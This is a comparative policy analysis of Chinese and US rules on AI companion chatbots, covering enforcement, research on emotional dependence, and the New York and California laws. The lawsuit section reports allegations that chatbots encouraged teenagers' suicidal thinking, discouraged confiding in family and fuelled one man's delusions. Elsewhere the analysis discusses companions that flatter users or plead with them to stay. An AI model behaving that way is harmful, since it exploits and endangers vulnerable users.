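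Most of the apps the newspaper followed changed after it published its report. The internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had EchoMe withdrawn from app stores, and the app had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao began requiring identity checks for adults. Another app, MoMood, suspended its whole service on 21 May. When the reporters tried it again on 14 July, users under 18 had to supply a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or help with their emotions.

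Miaowu Xiaoshouji was an exception. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026) reports that on 15 July the app had added identity checks but still offered many sexually suggestive characters, some presented as 16 years old.

The larger apps restricted minors in different ways. Xingye required a guardian's details, offered minors fewer agents and shut them out between 22:00 and 06:00, according to press reports that Yuan and colleagues collected. Maoxiang blocked interaction in its minor mode and showed reminders after two hours. In August, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) found in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* that apps such as EVE and MoMood asked adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

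A month after the rules took effect, Beijing News (2026) reported in *AI陪伴新规满月* that minors could still get round these checks. It described a pupil in the final year of junior secondary school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months and held four accounts, three of them registered as adult. The minor account steered her towards friendship, while the adult ones offered mostly romance and had no time limit. A company can therefore follow the rule on minors for one of her accounts and still provide the forbidden service through the other three.

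Li Di, the chief executive of the AI company Nextie, told China News Weekly that most companion products spend about ten times as much on computing as they can expect to earn. Some smaller companies therefore attract users for free and rely on adult content to persuade a fraction of them to pay. Li expects products built on such content to fail under the new rules. He also thinks some initial overcorrection could help the industry agree on how to behave, though it would harm users who lost a companion in July.

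### Enforcement

The CAC ran two relevant campaigns in 2026. The first, against misuse of AI in general, began in April. The CAC said in a notice of 6 July 2026 that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products nationwide, including websites, apps and agents. Tian gives the same figure for Shanghai alone and treats all the products as agents, which is probably a mistake. The figure is weak evidence about the companion rules, because the work was done before they took effect and concentrated on problems such as unregistered models and missing AI labels.

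The campaign's second phase overlapped with the new rules. According to a CAC notice of 2 September 2026, regulators had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts. Most of the examples concerned AI-generated videos, false news and impersonation. One example involved agents on four platforms whose names the CAC partly masked. The agents' profiles and conversations contained obscene material and other content harmful to minors. The CAC said platforms refusing to correct such problems would face warnings, fines, removal or closure, but it did not say which penalty each of the four had received.

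In July the CAC also started a four-month campaign to protect minors online. The first phase covered AI software that creates unsuitable characters and produces suggestive content, along with many problems unrelated to AI. In the second phase, regulators were to examine how apps verify users who enter or leave minor mode, and whether the mode has addictive features. The verification check addresses the loophole used by the pupil with four accounts, if inspectors also look for children who never enter minor mode.

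These campaigns mainly counted obscene or illegal material, which regulators can recognise from a screenshot, unlike emotional dependence. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told People's Daily that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove a platform has done its duty. Yao said regulators should also ask whether the product's design encourages endless interaction and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

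### Whether reminders and limits reduce dependence

The rules assume that people will depend less on a chatbot if it reminds them of the time and that it is an AI, and if children's use is limited. China has tried time limits before. From November 2019, minors could play online games for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 22:00 and 08:00. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common.

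The study's data did not identify players' ages, so a fall among minors could have gone unnoticed among adult accounts. The study also covers games, and a player who wants a particular game may behave differently from a child who wants comfort. Still, the result is discouraging for the two-hour reminder, which is weaker than the gaming rules. Xingye's night-time block is closer to those rules, and minors could get around it in the same way, with borrowed or false adult accounts.

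*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on chatbots. It describes a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

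Among people who discussed personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who had open-ended conversations, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. The study measured stated preferences, which may differ from later behavior, and a shift in preference is much milder than dependence. It did not test reminders or time limits.

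Even so, talking for five minutes a day was enough to change where participants said they would seek support, and someone who talks that briefly will never see the two-hour reminder. The reminder may help someone who loses track of time at night, but it does little about a habit that builds up over weeks. Participants also used an ordinary chatbot that had not been instructed to act as an emotional supporter, which makes even a conditional exemption for question answering and work assistants harder to defend.

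Shi and colleagues propose measures aimed at the longer term. Companies would warn new users that repeated conversations may change whom they turn to for support, and would tell them when a practical exchange had become emotional. Regulators would limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, because shared memory builds familiarity. Nobody has shown that these measures would work either. The memory limit would also remove what many RedNote users most wanted to preserve.

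Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, published in 2024, which found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label weakens the effect. Telling people that they are talking to a machine could therefore discourage dependence, or it could make the support less useful to a lonely person who has no one else to ask.

The case for reminding users that they are talking to AI is strongest when they are confused. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar interviewed by Xinhua, thinks systems should tell people "This is a machine, not a real person" when they begin to mistake a virtual bond for a real relationship. But several users told China News Weekly that they had always known they were talking to AI. Yao suspects that children, too, gradually stop caring whether they are talking to a machine, as long as it answers and satisfies them.

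China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (November 2026) describes adults with similar motives. At one point, Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing, always had her phone in her hand and felt anxious when she could not reach her chatbot. She valued it because it listened at any hour, which friends and family could not easily do. She would have learned nothing new from a notice that it was a chatbot. She eventually recognised that she needed professional help and returned to counselling.

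## How American laws and lawsuits handle the same harms

The death most often cited in Chinese policy circles took place in Florida, and American legislators acted before the CAC. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine and to have a protocol for users who speak of suicide. Companies can largely choose how to do this, but they can be taken to court if they fail.

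### The case for each approach

The argument for the American approach is that a company understands its product better than a legislature can. The company can choose the safeguards that work and replace them when its model changes, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to choose well. Singer and Sheehan see this latitude as a fundamental difference between California's treatment of self-harm and China's. Supporters of SB 243 also valued having a legal duty at all. When the governor signed the bill, Megan Garcia, the mother of the boy who died in Florida, said there was finally a law requiring companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts, according to a press release from its author, Senator Steve Padilla.

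The Chinese reply is that courts act only after someone has been hurt. Xin argues that people who have grown attached to a chatbot should not have to bear the consequences alone. A regulator can also order a change in many apps at once, before anyone is hurt. But it can impose a poor safeguard just as widely. The human takeover in the CAC's draft could have been one, because it might have frightened the people it was meant to help.

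Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and prescribed safeguards for larger-scale threats. Companion chatbots do not fit neatly into either category. A family can have a legal claim after a suicide, but when a teenager slowly stops seeing friends, there is rarely an injury that a court can trace to a product.

### The first laws in New York and California

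The two states define a companion differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines it as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends on what the system can do, so a general chatbot probably counts unless it is used only for something like customer service or technical help.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion by what the system is designed to do. The system must do three things to simulate a sustained relationship: remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that waits for the user to mention feelings may therefore fall outside the law. The law may also exclude chatbots designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency.

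New York and California also differ on who must receive three-hour reminders. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires companies to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. California's reminder also suggests a break, but companies must send it only to users they know are minors. Adults there get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Adults using an app sold as an AI girlfriend may never see one, because few would make that mistake.

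New York and California both require a suicide protocol for users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, calls for reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. California requires a similar referral and a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and companies must publish the details. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Neither law requires companies to have a person join the conversation or call the user's family.

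California's law includes a private right of action, so an injured person can sue under it without waiting for a regulator. That person can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025). That money goes to a suicide prevention fund, not to the victim. According to Xin, the New York bill originally had a general private right to sue, but legislators removed it over concerns about excessive litigation.

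New York's penalty is still much heavier than China's. The highest ordinary fine under China's final measures is 100,000 yuan, about what New York can seek for a single day.

### Stricter rules for minors

Earlier versions of California's SB 243 were stricter than the final law. The January 2025 version would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or urging them to use the service more. Xin reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too thin to justify government intervention. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July text, still described a duty to prevent manipulative engagement strategies, but the final law has no such duty. It also doesn't require the independent audits that the state Chamber of Commerce and the lobby group TechNet had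 opposed. A stricter bill, listed in GovBuddy's *AB 1064* (2026), would have banned companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm children, but the governor vetoed it.

Much of this returned a year later in SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. By default, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

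Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The audit requirement has also returned, with the first audits due by 2029. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably spares many specialised companion apps.

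The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in committee, according to a California Legislature analysis, but OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Earlier versions would have let families seek punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but legislators removed both provisions, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026).

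The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when neither law would require a break reminder for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion would come six months before the replacement duties start.

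New York went further in some respects. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill banning a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The bans in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies. With minors, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a human character, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or imply a personal or professional relationship.

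Read literally, these bans would stop a general chatbot from playing Romeo for a drama student or posing as a maths teacher, whereas China's final measures still allow virtual study partners. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour.

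The New York law also bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The ban addresses the familiarity that worries Shi and colleagues, but it has no exception for safety. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday and returns on Wednesday, the chatbot may have to respond as if he had never mentioned it. California's rule on memory, by contrast, expressly allows a company to keep information needed for a child's safety.

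American companies have about nine weeks between the signing and the start date. Chinese companies had about fourteen, and three of the largest removed user-created agents from their main chatbots. American companies could likewise decide it is easier to exclude minors.

### Other states and Washington

Other states had enacted companion-chatbot laws by June 2026, according to the map in MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Gluck thinks more may copy California or New York when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

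Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children and sent questions to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The inquiry collects information and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law. That autumn Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bipartisan GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. At the end of October 2026, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

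The White House has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous rules. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that such an order, unlike an act of Congress, does not itself override state laws. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation, but said it should leave state child-safety laws in place. That makes the rules for minors safer from preemption than the notices for adults.

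### The lawsuits

The lawsuits rest mainly on older law, such as product liability, negligence and consumer protection. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, and Google in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had lured him with addictive design and inappropriate content, and that a chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he ended his life.

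In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that the chatbot had caused the death.

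Character.AI and Google settled this and several other cases in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The settlements spared the families a trial but left the speech question unresolved.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thinking, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. A press release from Senator Steve Padilla on Adam's Law treats the allegations as fact, stating that Raine died after "coaching by ChatGPT".

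A third case involves an adult. According to Singer and Sheehan, the suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged conspiratorial delusions that led a Connecticut man to kill his mother and himself. The crisis protocols in New York and California would probably not have helped the mother, because they apply to talk of suicide or self-harm, not to paranoia about someone else. Courts can at least consider such a claim under general liability law. China's final measures might have required the company to act earlier, since they cover extreme emotional swings.

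In October 2026, eight states jointly sued OpenAI. Levy reports that they accuse it of violating state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. If they succeed, attorneys general will be able to act without a chatbot statute, and companies will face claims about adults whom the newer laws barely protect.

Supporters of stricter rules have lost patience with the courts. In April, three months after the Character.AI settlements, Adam's Law co-author Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained in a statement published by Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that no platform had been held accountable. This is a serious criticism of a system that relies on lawsuits to make failure expensive, because a settlement gives other companies no ruling to follow.

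### One conversation under each set of rules

For the table, suppose a company knows that a user is a 16-year-old girl. She talks to its romantic chatbot for four hours and then says she wants to die.

| Rules | The romance | The four hours | When she says she wants to die | Who can act if the provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Pop-up after two hours suggesting a break | Prepared message offering help; human takeover and a call to her guardian if she explicitly says she will do it | Regulators: warning, correction order or suspension |
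| China, final measures | Banned | Reminder every two hours | Calming reply; assistance and a call to her guardian or contact if her intention is clear | Regulators, who can also fine up to 200,000 yuan |
| California, December 2026 | Allowed, with limits on sexual content | Reminder after three hours | Referral to a crisis service | Anyone injured by the violation can sue |
| California, from July 2027 | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Limit of one hour a session and two a day unless a parent changes it | Referral; if the threat is credible and imminent, an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline | She or her parents can sue for actual harm; prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child |
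| New York, December 2026 | Allowed | Notice at the start and after three hours that it is not human | Referral to a crisis service | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, from January 2027 | Chatbot may not claim human emotions or a personal relationship | Same notice | Same referral | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |

Her exact words matter most in China, where a company could reasonably respond to "I want to die" with a comforting message but not yet call her parents, because the words may express despair without stating a plan. In New York and California, the same words should be enough for a referral.

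The rules also differ on whether the company must tell anyone else about the crisis. The American laws in force in December 2026 do not require it. Lecher writes that Adam's Law will require companies to alert parents, but the law's text lets them connect the child to a helpline instead. It also forbids alerts that could put the child in serious danger, an exception that China's Article 13 lacks. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could become evidence in a lawsuit.

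If she had registered as an adult, California's current law would give her only the crisis referral, and the company could let the romantic conversation continue all night. China's final measures would still require the two-hour reminders and, because every user must name a contact, a call to that person if her intention was clear. Both American states are adding age checks. California will require companies to use an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or treat every user as a child. New York will accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. That would close the loophole used by the Chinese pupil with three adult accounts, unless she borrowed an adult's identity.

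### Values and procedures

Xin's comparison of the CAC's draft with the two American laws of 2025 is the most systematic attempt to explain these differences. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and leaves users to manage their relationship with it, so it provides procedures such as a notice, a hotline number and a route to court. Chinese law, in Xin's view, treats the user as vulnerable and as part of a family and a society, so it requires companies to build values into the product and bring in relatives when something goes wrong.

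This contrast largely holds for adults. The New York and California statutes do not stop a companion from flattering a lonely 40-year-old or pleading with him to stay, but China bans companions from pleasing users of any age so excessively that they become dependent. The draft also required training datasets to conform to socialist core values, while neither American law sets requirements for the values in training data.

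Xin's contrast between Chinese and American law is out of date for minors. Adam's Law restricts flattery, simulated romance and emotional reliance, and New York bans even the suggestion of a personal relationship. Both rest on a judgment about what kind of bond a child should have with a machine, which Xin considers distinctive of China. Xin also found no special data protection in the earlier American laws, but Adam's Law limits what companies may do with children's chats. Meanwhile, the CAC dropped its requirement for human takeover and relaxed its rule on training data.

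The American turn towards design rules strengthens the free-speech objection. Xin cites *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), in which a federal appeals court treated computer source code as speech, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised platforms' curation of content as protected editorial choice. *Bernstein* is weak support, because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. A ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" still looks more vulnerable than a time limit, because the ban depends on what the chatbot says.

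Individual claims have limits too. Under Adam's Law, emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, so a child who has become dependent but not seriously distressed may have no case. A family must also find a lawyer, prove that the violation caused the harm and wait, perhaps for years, while the product stays on sale.

China's system avoids that delay but gives the state more chances to see intimate information. Companies must look for signs of extreme emotion and collect an emergency contact for every user, and the country's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police. California's annual reports contain counts and protocols but no personal details, though a lawsuit can expose a family's private messages to the other side's lawyers.

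The Chinese measures also offer little to the person harmed. They rely on regulators to punish violations, and because a fine does not compensate the family, parents who want damages would have to bring a claim under the general rules of the Civil Code. New York's chatbot laws also leave enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek restitution and damages under the 2026 law. Families can still sue under ordinary liability law, as Garcia did in Florida.
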